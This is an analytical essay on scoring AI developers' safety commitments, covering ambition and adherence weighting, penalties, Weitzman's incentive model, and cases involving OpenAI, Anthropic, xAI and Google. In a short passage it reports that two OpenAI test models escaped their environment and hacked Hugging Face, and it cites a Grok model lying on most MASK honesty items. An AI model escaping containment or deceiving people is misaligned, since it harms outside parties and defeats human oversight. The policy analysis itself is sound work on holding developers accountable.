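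A Rasch analysis can handle some missing answers, but a scorer can't treat these as missing at random, because developers choose which commitments to make. If students could choose which exam questions to answer, the hardest question might look easy because the only two students who attempted it got it right. Pass rates are therefore useful mainly for common lists, or for texts that several developers have signed. Even then, the developers that refused to sign are missing, just as the US is missing from Kyoto's 36 countries.

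### The Campbell paradigm

Psychologists have used the Rasch model to infer people's attitudes from their behavior. The more demanding the things a person does, the stronger the attitude researchers infer. For example, many people who care slightly about the environment recycle paper, but fewer cycle to work, and fewer still give up owning a car. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) describes this approach, which builds on an idea that the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed more than 50 years earlier.

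Campbell originally suggested a stricter model, developed by Louis Guttman, in which anyone who does a difficult thing also does every easier one. Kaiser and Wilson consider this unrealistic and prefer the Rasch model because it uses probabilities and allows exceptions. The White House scores contain an exception. Inflection earned 11 of the 30 points and OpenAI earned 25, but Inflection earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team and OpenAI didn't. Guttman's model rules out this result, whereas the Rasch model makes it unlikely but possible. Only many such results would suggest that the indicators don't measure a single underlying quality.

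This approach suits the study of safety culture because it gives more weight to demanding behaviour than to statements that require little. It also offers a way to understand developers that profess concern about safety but break demanding promises. Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, suggest that people may seem not to act on their attitudes partly because researchers ignore how difficult the actions are. A developer's concern for safety could likewise be sincere but only strong enough for it to keep the easier promises.

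One difficulty in applying the method to companies is that it assumes a given action is about equally demanding for everyone. This is plausible for people recycling paper in one town, but AI developers' businesses differ much more. Keeping model weights secret is normal practice for a company that sells access to its models, but a company that releases its weights would have to abandon its strategy to keep them secret.

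The method can also become circular. A scorer who infers that a developer cares about safety because it kept promises that were hard to keep can't then use that attitude to explain why it kept them. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this by measuring the attitude with one set of behaviours and using it to predict a different set. They tested this with data on the 1984 US presidential election. Using voters' opinions of and feelings about the two candidates before the election, they correctly identified how 87% of voters later reported voting, compared with 58% without this information. A scorer could similarly use some commitments to estimate how much each developer cares about safety, then check whether the estimate predicts behaviour on others.

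They also require researchers to predict which behaviours should be harder and then compare this order with the results. This check is useful even without a full Rasch analysis, because a scorer can estimate the cost of each commitment before looking at the pass rates. Reporting a model's capabilities should cost little, and all 16 companies did it. Helping citizens understand AI should also cost a large company fairly little, yet none of the 16 earned the point. This mismatch suggests that companies neglected public education or that the scorers' standard was unusually strict, and the scorer should find out which before giving the commitment a high cost rating.

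### Measuring the depth of trade agreements

Trade researchers have applied the Rasch model to promises themselves. Dür and colleagues used Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition of depth to compare 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. They recorded which of 48 provisions, such as rules on investment and intellectual property, each agreement contained. In this version of the model, an agreement "passes" by including a provision, whether or not the countries later follow it.

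They also tried a much simpler measure, counting how many of seven key provisions each agreement contained. One was a goal of removing nearly all tariffs, and the other six were substantive rules in areas such as services and public procurement. A statement that countries "desire" to open their markets didn't count. The count and the Rasch measure had a correlation of 0.90, so the Rasch measure's extra complexity made little difference to the results.

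A similar count could work for AI developers. The scorer would choose perhaps seven demanding promises, such as independent audits or delaying a release after a failed test, and record which ones each developer had made in firm language. Because there are only a dozen or so safety frameworks to compare, this count is probably more reliable than a Rasch analysis. It also avoids some of the problems with secrecy, because anyone can read the wording of a published promise.

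The count would still measure what developers wrote, which is only a proxy for what they gave up. Dür and colleagues left flexibility and enforcement provisions out of their measure, so an agreement full of escape clauses could still rate as deep. They could, however, check their measure against changes in trade. Trade agreements increased trade on average, and the deep ones accounted for most of the increase. AI scorers have no comparable outcome, since the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened. They could instead check whether developers with higher counts delay more releases or spend a larger share of their budgets on testing than they did before.

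## Combining ambition and adherence in a score

Suppose a scorer lists ten safety actions and weights each by ambition, using ratings like those in the last three sections. The four easy actions are worth 1 point each, the three medium ones 2 points each, and the three hard ones 4 points each, for a total of 22 points.

Three hypothetical developers respond to the list differently. Developer A promises only the four easy actions and does them. Developer B promises all ten and does seven: the four easy ones, two medium and one hard. Developer C promises nothing but does the four easy actions and two medium ones. The deadline for every promise has passed, and outsiders can check whether each was kept.

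| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | 100% (4/4) | 70% (7/10) | None |
| Weighted adherence rate | 100% (4/4) | 55% (12/22) | None |
| Weighted common list | 18% (4/22) | 55% (12/22) | 36% (8/22) |

### Why weighting an own-promise list doesn't help

The obvious way to give credit for ambition is to weight each promise:

weighted adherence rate = weight of promises kept / weight of promises made

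The weights don't change A's score, because A kept all its promises and the numerator and denominator are therefore equal whatever the weights are. B's score falls from 70% to 55%, because two of its three broken promises were hard. The weights therefore widen A's lead over B from 30 points to 45, although they were meant to reward ambition.

C made no promises to divide by, so it has no score, but it should stay in the table, marked "did not promise". Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*. They recommend that countries that fail a minimum standard stay in the ranking, because excluding them encourages countries to fail deliberately.

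Weighting promises by ambition can also raise a score, if the harder promises are kept better than the easier ones. Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, found this pattern among the governments of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. He rated commitments as high or low in ambition by their verbs, counting "enhance" as high and "continue" as low. Of the 21 commitments from the 1996 summit with compliance scores, the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78% and the other nine averaged 60%. Counting the ambitious ones double would raise the overall average from 70% to 73%.

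This is weak evidence that ambitious promises are easier to keep. A verb shows how firmly leaders committed, not how hard the promise is to keep, and they may save firm verbs for things they have already decided to do. Kirton's method also gives a low ambition rating to a promise to enforce UN resolutions against Iraq and Libya, because it begins with "We reaffirm our determination". That promise and one other scored 25% each for adherence. Without those two, the low-ambition average would be 70%, and the gap would shrink by more than half.

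Kirton also gives an ambition-adjusted score of 61% for the 2025 summit, compared with 75% before adjustment. But he reports averages of 78% for the 12 ambitious commitments and 35% for the other eight. The ordinary average of all 20 is therefore 61%, so either one of his figures is wrong or the adjustment changed nothing.

### What a weighted common list changes

On a weighted common list, each developer's score is the total weight of the actions it took, divided by the list's 22 points. B now comes first with 55%, C second with 36% and A last with 18%. An action that a developer never promised has no wording to rate for specificity, so the weights should reflect only stringency and cost.

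Any positive weights would put B first, C second and A last, because B did everything that C did plus one hard action, and C did everything that A did plus two medium actions.

The weights matter more when developers do different things. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that weights in a sum like this work as trade-offs, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. Here, one hard action is worth four easy ones, so a developer that did only one hard action would tie with A.

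Scorers who think no amount of easy work makes up for neglecting the hard actions could use the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of easy, medium and hard actions done and takes the cube root. B did 100% of the easy actions, 67% of the medium ones and 33% of the hard ones, so it would score 61%. A and C would both score zero because neither did anything hard, which hides the fact that C did more than A. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn about the same problem in wellbeing indices, where one zero makes a country's whole score zero, whatever else it has achieved.

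Like any list of conduct applied to all developers, however, the weighted list does not account for broken promises. B would score 55% even if it had promised nothing.

### Subtracting a penalty for broken promises

A scorer can put the promises back in by subtracting something for each one that a developer broke:

score = (weight of actions done − penalty × weight of broken promises) / total weight

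B broke one medium promise and two hard ones, which together weigh 10 points. A and C broke none, so the penalty affects only B.

| Penalty per point | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 55% | 36% | B, C, A |
| 0.4 | 18% | 36% | 36% | B and C tie, then A |
| 0.6 | 18% | 27% | 36% | C, B, A |
| 0.8 | 18% | 18% | 36% | C, then A and B tie |
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 36% | C, A, B |

B can therefore come first or last, depending on how bad the scorer thinks it is to break a promise, which is a judgment that calculation can't settle.

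The case for a high penalty is that other people act on promises. A government might drop a bill on testing because developers have promised to test, or a competitor might slow down because it expects others to do the same. If developers then break their promises, both are worse off than they would have been without the promises, because they gave up their other options. A penalty of 1 treats this harm as equal to the good that keeping the promise would have done.

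The case for a low penalty is that ambitious promises are useful even when developers break some of them. In *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes*, von Furstenberg (2008) observes that parties to international agreements habitually promise somewhat more than anyone expects them to deliver, and argues that this is predictable and, up to a point, productive. Breaking a promise misleads fewer people when everyone already expects less than was promised.

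A high penalty for broken promises can also discourage useful ones, as Stein-Perlman said shaming can. Suppose that promising an action raises the chance that a developer does it from 30% to 60%. For each point of weight, the promise adds 0.3 points to the developer's expected score for its actions, but there is a 40% chance that the developer breaks it and incurs the penalty. The developer's expected score therefore rises only if the penalty is below 0.75. Above that, a developer that cares about its score should not make the promise, unless the scorer also rewards honest targets.

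A low penalty seems more sensible for a general ranking, because any penalty above 0.4 puts B below C, which did less for safety and made no commitments that outsiders could hold it to. A higher penalty makes sense for particular promises that others clearly relied on, such as one a developer made in exchange for lighter regulation.

The scorer also has to decide what counts as a broken promise. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which researchers use to score G7 governments, gives +1 for full compliance and −1 for failure. It gives 0 for work in progress, or when something outside the executive branch prevented the government from acting. If B were halfway through one of its missing hard actions, a scorer using this rule would count 6 points of broken promises instead of 10. The penalty at which B ties with C would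 then rise from 0.4 to 0.67.

The G7 scale subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success, but this penalty of 1 disappears when researchers convert the average score into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. B's seven successes and three failures average +0.4, which converts to 70%, the same as its ordinary adherence rate. A still gets 100%. A score of −1 works as a penalty only if the list also includes actions that a developer neither promised nor took, each scored 0.

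### Four alternatives to a penalty

A scorer can avoid choosing a penalty by reporting ambition and adherence separately. Ambition is the share of the 22 points that the developer promised, and adherence is the share of those promised points that it delivered. A gets 18% for ambition and 100% for adherence, while B gets 100% and 55%. Juricevic also separated the two in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, rating each commitment's ambition from 0 to 5 before scoring compliance with it.

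Readers learn much more from the two numbers together than from either one alone, but the numbers don't produce a ranking unless one developer is ahead on both. Otherwise, readers who want a ranking have to weigh the numbers against each other, and a company's press office can quote only the better number. The two numbers also leave out what C did, since C gets 0% for ambition and no adherence score. A third number, taken from the weighted common list, would cover C's conduct.

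Plotting ambition against adherence makes the pattern easier to see when there are many developers. A would be in the corner for modest promises and high adherence, and B would be in the opposite corner, with more ambitious promises and lower adherence. C could not be plotted. A plot can also mislead readers about developers with few promises, because luck affects their adherence scores more. If every developer had a 90% chance of keeping each promise, one with four promises would have a 66% chance of a perfect record, but one with ten would have only a 35% chance. The corner for modest promises and perfect adherence would therefore fill up even if all developers were equally reliable. Adding an error bar to each point would help.

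Another option is to compare adherence only on promises that the developers share. A and B share the four easy ones, and both score 100%, so A no longer looks more reliable than B. This comparison is fair, but it ignores B's other promises, including the hard one it kept and the three it broke. Adding a developer that made only one promise would reduce the comparison to that promise at most, and adding C would leave nothing to compare. The method works better for a shared text such as the White House commitments.

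Multiplying ambition by adherence gives a single number, and the grading rubric by Alaga and colleagues suggests a similar product for safety frameworks. A gets 18% × 100% = 18%, and B gets 100% × 55% = 55%. These are the same scores as on the weighted common list, and this isn't a coincidence:

(weight promised / total weight) × (weight kept / weight promised) = weight kept / total weight

The weight promised cancels out, so the product doesn't penalize broken promises. If B had promised all ten actions and done only the four easy ones, it would have tied with A at 18%, despite breaking six promises. The product differs from the common list only in giving developers no credit for actions they didn't promise. C would drop from 36% to 0%, below A, although it did more than A.

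Of the four approaches, reporting separate numbers loses the least information, especially if conduct is included as a third number. A scorer who needs a single ranking can use the weighted common list and state the penalties at which the order would change, which are 0.4 and 0.8 for B.

### How much can four promises show?

A's 100% score is based on only four promises. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is a standard way to estimate a developer's underlying reliability from a record like this. For four promises kept out of four, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 100%.

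The lower end is easy to check. If A had a 40% chance of keeping each promise, it would keep all four about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The exact method excludes values that would make such a good record less than 2.5% likely, so 40% is about the lowest value it includes.

| Promises kept | Adherence rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
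| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

A developer would have to keep about 35 promises without a miss before the lower end reached 90%.

The intervals for A and B overlap a great deal. If the three broken promises were spread at random among the 14 that A and B made, all three would land on B about 33% of the time. The gap between 100% and 70% could therefore easily be luck, even before accounting for B's promises being harder.

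Weighting makes the problem slightly worse, because a few heavy items dominate the result. A common approximation for the effective number of items is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For B's ten promises, this is 22² / 64, or about 7.6. One more hard action would raise B's weighted score by 18 points.

These intervals estimate how a developer would do on similar promises. There is no sampling error in the fact that A kept its four promises. The calculation also assumes that promises succeed or fail independently, but one budget cut or rushed launch can break several at once, so the real uncertainty is usually larger. Intervals based on easy promises also can't show how A would handle hard ones.

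Mistakes by the scorer add to this. With the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used, changing one judgement moves a company's score by about 3 points. With only four promises, it would move A's score by 25 points.

### Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

Weights are value judgements, as the OECD handbook stresses, and giving every item the same weight is a judgement too. A scorer can't prove that a hard action deserves 4 points instead of 3 or 9, but can test whether other reasonable weights change the developers' ranking.

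For the invented developers, a reasonable set of weights would never count a medium action for more than a hard one, or an easy action for more than a medium one. Here are three sets that follow this rule:

| Easy, medium, hard | A | B | C | Penalty at which B ties with C | Penalty at which B ties with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 70% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18% | 55% | 36% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
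| 1, 3, 9 | 10% | 48% | 25% | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The percentages, which assume no penalty, change a lot between rows, but the order stays the same. The penalties at which B loses its lead change much less. If *m* is the weight of a medium action and *h* the weight of a hard one, B ties with C when the penalty is *h* / (*m* + 2*h*). As long as *h* is at least as large as *m*, this lies between one third and one half. B ties with A at (2*m* + *h*) / (*m* + 2*h*), which lies between one half and 1.

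So B comes first under any of these weights if the penalty is below one third, and last if it is above 1. Between those values, B's rank can depend on the weights. In this example, disagreements about the ranking should mostly be about the penalty.

With more developers and more items, a computer can try thousands of sets of weights that keep the items in the same order of importance. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applied this approach to an index by Tortoise that ranks countries on AI. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) instead looks for the weights that would rank a chosen country as high as possible. This is a good test when a scorer is suspected of favouritism. If even the most favourable weights can't lift a developer above fifth place, the choice of weights isn't what kept it out of the top four.

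Both tests are easy to try on SaferAI's stringency scores for twelve safety frameworks, in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Instead of SaferAI's equal weights, suppose that each of the four dimensions in turn counts for 40% and the other three for 20%:

| Developer | Rank with SaferAI's weights | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 |
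| Meta | 4 | 4–5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4–6 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 5–8 |
| Amazon | 7 | 6–7 |
| xAI | 8 | 6–9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8–9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10–11 |
| Naver | 11 | 10–11 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 |

The top three and bottom three keep the same members, while Microsoft and xAI each move across four places. Some gaps in the middle are under half a point, so rounding in the published scores could change a few of these ranks. No weights could put any developer except Anthropic or OpenAI first, because each of the other ten scored lower than one of those two in every dimension.

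The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, similarly reports that changing its weights or its way of combining scores mainly affected a few countries in the middle of the ranking.

The formula should be tested in the same way as the weights. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 ways of combining scores, using ten fictitious countries. Most gave rankings close to those from a simple average, and the countries that moved most were the two with extreme strengths and weaknesses. A developer with very modest promises and perfect adherence has that kind of profile, so its rank will depend on the formula more than most developers' ranks do.

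A scorer should also look for items that count twice. Juricevic's scale for a commitment's significance adds its ambition score to a novelty score, but changing the status quo or raising a new issue earns points for both. An item can also count for too little, because its stated weight may differ from its real influence on the results, a problem that *Ratings and rankings* (2011) examines. In the invented example, the four easy actions make up 18% of the points but don't affect the order, because A, B and C all did them.

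### A checklist for judging a published score

- **Whose list is it?** If each developer is scored only on its own promises, the scores can't rank developers, even with weights.
- **How many promises are behind each percentage?** With fewer than about ten, even a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability.
- **Where are the developers that promised nothing?** They should appear in the table, with their conduct if possible.
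- **What is a hard action worth?** Look for the weights, and for items that count twice.
- **What does a broken promise cost?** If the penalty is zero, the score measures conduct. If it isn't, check how far it could change before the order did.
- **Does the ranking survive other weights and formulas?** A range such as "sixth to ninth" is more honest than "eighth".
- **Can you redo the sums?** Without the individual judgements, nobody outside can run any of these tests.

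## How scores and laws change what developers promise

Publishing adherence scores gives developers a reason to change what they promise, and so does a law that fines them for breaking their own policies. Economists studied a similar problem in the Soviet Union, where factory managers could influence the targets their bonuses depended on.

### Weitzman's rule for honest targets

Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they tried to convince planners that their factories could produce very little. In 1971, the government began to let each factory choose its own target, with a larger bonus for a higher one. The economist Martin Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out which target a manager would choose. Leaving out a fixed sum that doesn't affect the choice, the reward for a target *T* and a result *y* is:

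- β*T* + α(*y* − *T*) if the factory meets its target
- β*T* − γ(*T* − *y*) if it falls short

Here β is the reward for each unit promised, α is the reward for each unit delivered beyond the target, and γ is the penalty for each unit short of the target.

Suppose an AI developer promises a number of hours of outside testing. It gets 2 points for every hundred hours it promises (β), gains 1 point for every hundred hours it delivers beyond the promise (α), and loses 4 points for every hundred hours it falls short (γ). If it knows that it will deliver 1,000 hours, an honest target of 1,000 scores 20 points, a target of 800 scores 18, and a target of 1,200 scores 16. The honest target scores highest whenever β lies between α and γ. If the developer got no points for ambition (β = 0), the honest target would score zero and a target of zero hours would score 10.

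Developers rarely know their results in advance. Suppose this one could deliver anything from 600 to 1,200 hours, with every number equally likely. Each extra hundred hours in the target gains it β − α, or 1 point, if it delivers them, and costs it γ − β, or 2 points, if it doesn't. It should therefore keep raising the target until:

chance of missing the target = (β − α) / (γ − α) = (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

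| Target (hours) | Chance of missing it | Expected points | Expected points if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 15 | 3 |
| 800 | 33% | 16 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 15 | −5 |
| 1,200 | 100% | 12 | −12 |

A developer that sets the best target every year should expect to miss one year in three. It would meet ten such targets in a row only about 1.7% of the time, so a perfect record over ten years would suggest that its targets were too low.

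A perfect record can also have more flattering explanations. Weitzman also considered a factory that can make up a shortfall through extra effort. If the effort costs less than the penalty, the factory always reaches its target, and it sets that target as if the penalty were equal to the cost of the effort. Suppose a developer loses 3 points for every hundred hours of extra testing. It would then set its target at 900 hours, expect to fall behind half the time, and always make up the shortfall. Its record would be perfect even though its target was more ambitious than before. A developer that dislikes risk would also miss fewer targets, because it would set them lower.

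### Giving credit for the promise itself

An adherence rate gives no credit for ambition or for doing more than promised, so α and β are both zero. The safest choice for a developer is therefore to promise as little as possible.

The problem remains if developers are scored on a common list of actions, with a penalty subtracted for broken promises. An action on the list earns the same credit whether or not the developer promised it, so α equals β. A promise can then lower the developer's score but can't raise it, unless making the promise helps the developer follow through.

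A scorer could instead give a developer one point for taking an action it promised, half a point for taking an action it didn't promise, and minus one point for failing to take an action it promised. If the developer has a chance *p* of taking the action, it earns an average of 2*p* − 1 points by promising and *p*/2 by staying silent, so promising gives it a higher average score when *p* is above two-thirds.

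Under these rules, the developer would miss fewer than a third of its promises, because only the riskiest would have a chance of success as low as two-thirds. If the chances were spread evenly between two-thirds and certainty, it would keep 83% of its promises on average, and given ten promises, it would keep them all about 16% of the time. A perfect score on yes-or-no promises is therefore weaker evidence of unambitious targets than a perfect score on numerical ones.

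Although a test protects the public equally well whether or not anyone promised it, Weitzman's justification for giving unpromised work half credit is that planners need to know in advance what they can count on. He would set β by the value of a promised unit, α by the value of an unexpected one, and γ by the harm of being let down.

### Where AI developers differ from Soviet factories

AI developers don't face a fixed α, β and γ. They respond to journalists, customers, employees and regulators, who reward and punish different things. Developers can also do two things that a factory manager could not. They can word a promise so that nobody can measure the result, whereas planners could count tonnes of steel, and they can revise their policies halfway through the year.

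AI developers may face a problem that Soviet factory managers had. If a factory did well, planners tended to give it a harder target next time, so managers had a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models how an enterprise weighs today's reward against tomorrow's harder target. Weitzman expected the 1971 reform to reduce this problem, because planners were supposed to fix the terms for five years. According to lecture slides by Grigoriadis, letting factories propose higher targets still failed, because planners raised the targets in the next period.

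AI developers could face a similar ratchet, since voluntary safety frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. But a law also binds a developer's rivals, whereas Soviet planners raised the target only for the factory that had done well. A developer that already follows a practice may welcome a law that imposes the same expense on its competitors.

### The allegations against OpenAI under SB 53

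California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework but doesn't reward it for writing an ambitious one. In February, The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating the law, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyberattack abilities as high, a level at which its Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that only models that could also work independently for long periods needed these safeguards, and it admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for this kind of independence, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on The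 Midas Project's tracking of company policies.

In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For every risk except manipulation, it defines three tiers of increasing capability.

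In September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any of the major models it released after May, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The company told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks.

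Readers could probably guess Astra's cyber tier from that rating, because tier 3 describes similar abilities. They couldn't guess its tier for loss of control, which The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. This is a watchdog's interpretation, not a legal finding.

### Would a vaguer framework have protected OpenAI?

The complaint relies on OpenAI's framework having named loss of control as a risk and divided it into numbered tiers. If OpenAI had promised only to "assess serious risks using suitable methods", it could have cited almost any safety test as proof that it had complied. Critics could have called the promise weak, but they would have struggled to show a breach.

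The framework's section on harmful manipulation is close to this. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and defines no tiers, so it's hard to fault the company for not assigning one.

Vague phrases also help OpenAI on the other risks. It uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and it warns that most of the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially. It commits to reviewing the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it could meet that commitment with an internal review it never published. A case about publication would therefore have to rest on other parts of the framework or on the law itself.

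SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a framework with no explanation would be a problem. But a developer can still protect itself by leaving much of its plan vague.

### One document for the law and another for the public

OpenAI designed a new framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

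Weitzman's model would predict that when a law punishes broken promises but gives no credit for making them, a developer puts as little as possible in the document that a regulator can enforce and keeps its ambitious promises elsewhere.

A developer can also have innocent reasons for having two documents. OpenAI explains that the laws define catastrophic risk differently from its own policy and apply only to models above certain amounts of computing power. Gallagher also argues that a fine of $1 million per violation does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. If so, the fine alone can't explain much careful drafting, although a company may worry more about a headline accusing it of breaking the law.

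Weak verification encourages promises that nobody can check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer is therefore safer promising an internal review than a published risk tier for every model, because outsiders can see at once when the tier is missing.

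Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. A claim can be checked only if it is specific enough that it could be false.

If California required each framework to specify a threshold, a deadline and the evidence for every major safeguard, omitting any of these would itself be a breach, so developers could no longer protect themselves by being vague. But the state could lock in poor standards. Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is a strength that the law is not prescriptive, because AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Gallagher prefers a system like American accounting's, where a specialist non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

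In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In July, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI's proposal would cover only behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Still, it shows that a developer may support a rule for the whole industry even where it has little reason to bind itself alone.

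### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic also cited its competitors when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies shows how much moved from firm commitments to softer ones:

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Pause, with an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
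| Security against theft by state-backed attackers | Required of Anthropic at a future capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Case that risks from automated AI research are acceptable | Required of Anthropic | A "strong argument" recommended for the whole industry |
| Public safety goals | No roadmap | A roadmap of goals that are "no hard commitments" |
| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |
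| Rivals with more effective safeguards | Could not trigger an upgrade | A significant effort to match them at comparable cost |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the changes mainly weaken its promises about future actions. An adherence rate would not reflect this, and it would not fall if Anthropic missed a roadmap goal.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old rules distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to adopt extremely costly safeguards or pause while its rivals carried on. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

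A developer that makes a conditional commitment also decides whether the condition has been met. If meeting the condition would trigger a severe consequence, that can bias the developer's measurement. The developer would keep a perfect adherence rate by never admitting that the condition had been met. This problem does not arise in Weitzman's model, where planners can see what a factory produced.

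Later events give Karnofsky's argument some support. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under version 3.0, crossing that threshold committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant roadmap goals, so it had less to lose by declaring the threshold met than under the old rules. But a company preparing to sell shares may also want investors to know that its research is speeding up. Removing the pause also did not make Anthropic's self-assessment fully reliable. METR concluded in its November review that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

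### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics accuse Anthropic of presenting the pause as more binding than it was. GovAI's reviewers agree that many people understood it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Yet a footnote had always contained an escape clause. At first, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cases where a rival had reached or was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

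A careful scorer would have read the footnote and given the commitment a lower cost rating than its reputation suggested. Anthropic technically withdrew the promise rather than breaking it, but people who trusted the company because of the pause commitment can still complain that they couldn't have relied on a promise it would remove once it became too costly. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

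GovAI's reviewers were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the existing risk. The reviewers preferred that Anthropic openly drop the commitment rather than keep one it wouldn't follow.

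The reviewers still worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk but defending the release won't signal danger as credibly as a pause would have, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also suggest inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. These suggestions weaken Anthropic's case, because competition hardly explains why a company can't promise a minimum number of safety staff, even if it explains why the company can't promise to pause.

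Weitzman's formula offers some support for the non-binding roadmap. With α at 1 and β at 2, reducing the penalty γ from 10 to 4 raises the optimal chance of missing a target from 11% to 33%, so a developer that faces milder consequences can set bolder goals. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic achieves every goal on the roadmap year after year, the goals are probably too easy.

### Thresholds at xAI and Google

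xAI's framework became stricter in one respect and looser in others. The final version of August 2025 dropped the capability thresholds in the February draft, which Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders. But it added a clear limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

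The limit wasn't demanding, since it allowed a model to lie almost half the time, but it was specific enough for outsiders to spot an apparent breach within days. Another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, later scored 49%, just under the limit. The promise may have changed xAI's behaviour, the company may have trained the model to do well on this particular test, or the score may be a coincidence.

Google promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which left more room for argument. In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. It later said it had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update,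 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

The jump in the score looks like a material increase, although comparing Deep Think with the standard model may exaggerate it. Google didn't define "material", so it could defend its decision more easily than xAI could defend scoring 71.9% when the limit was 50%.

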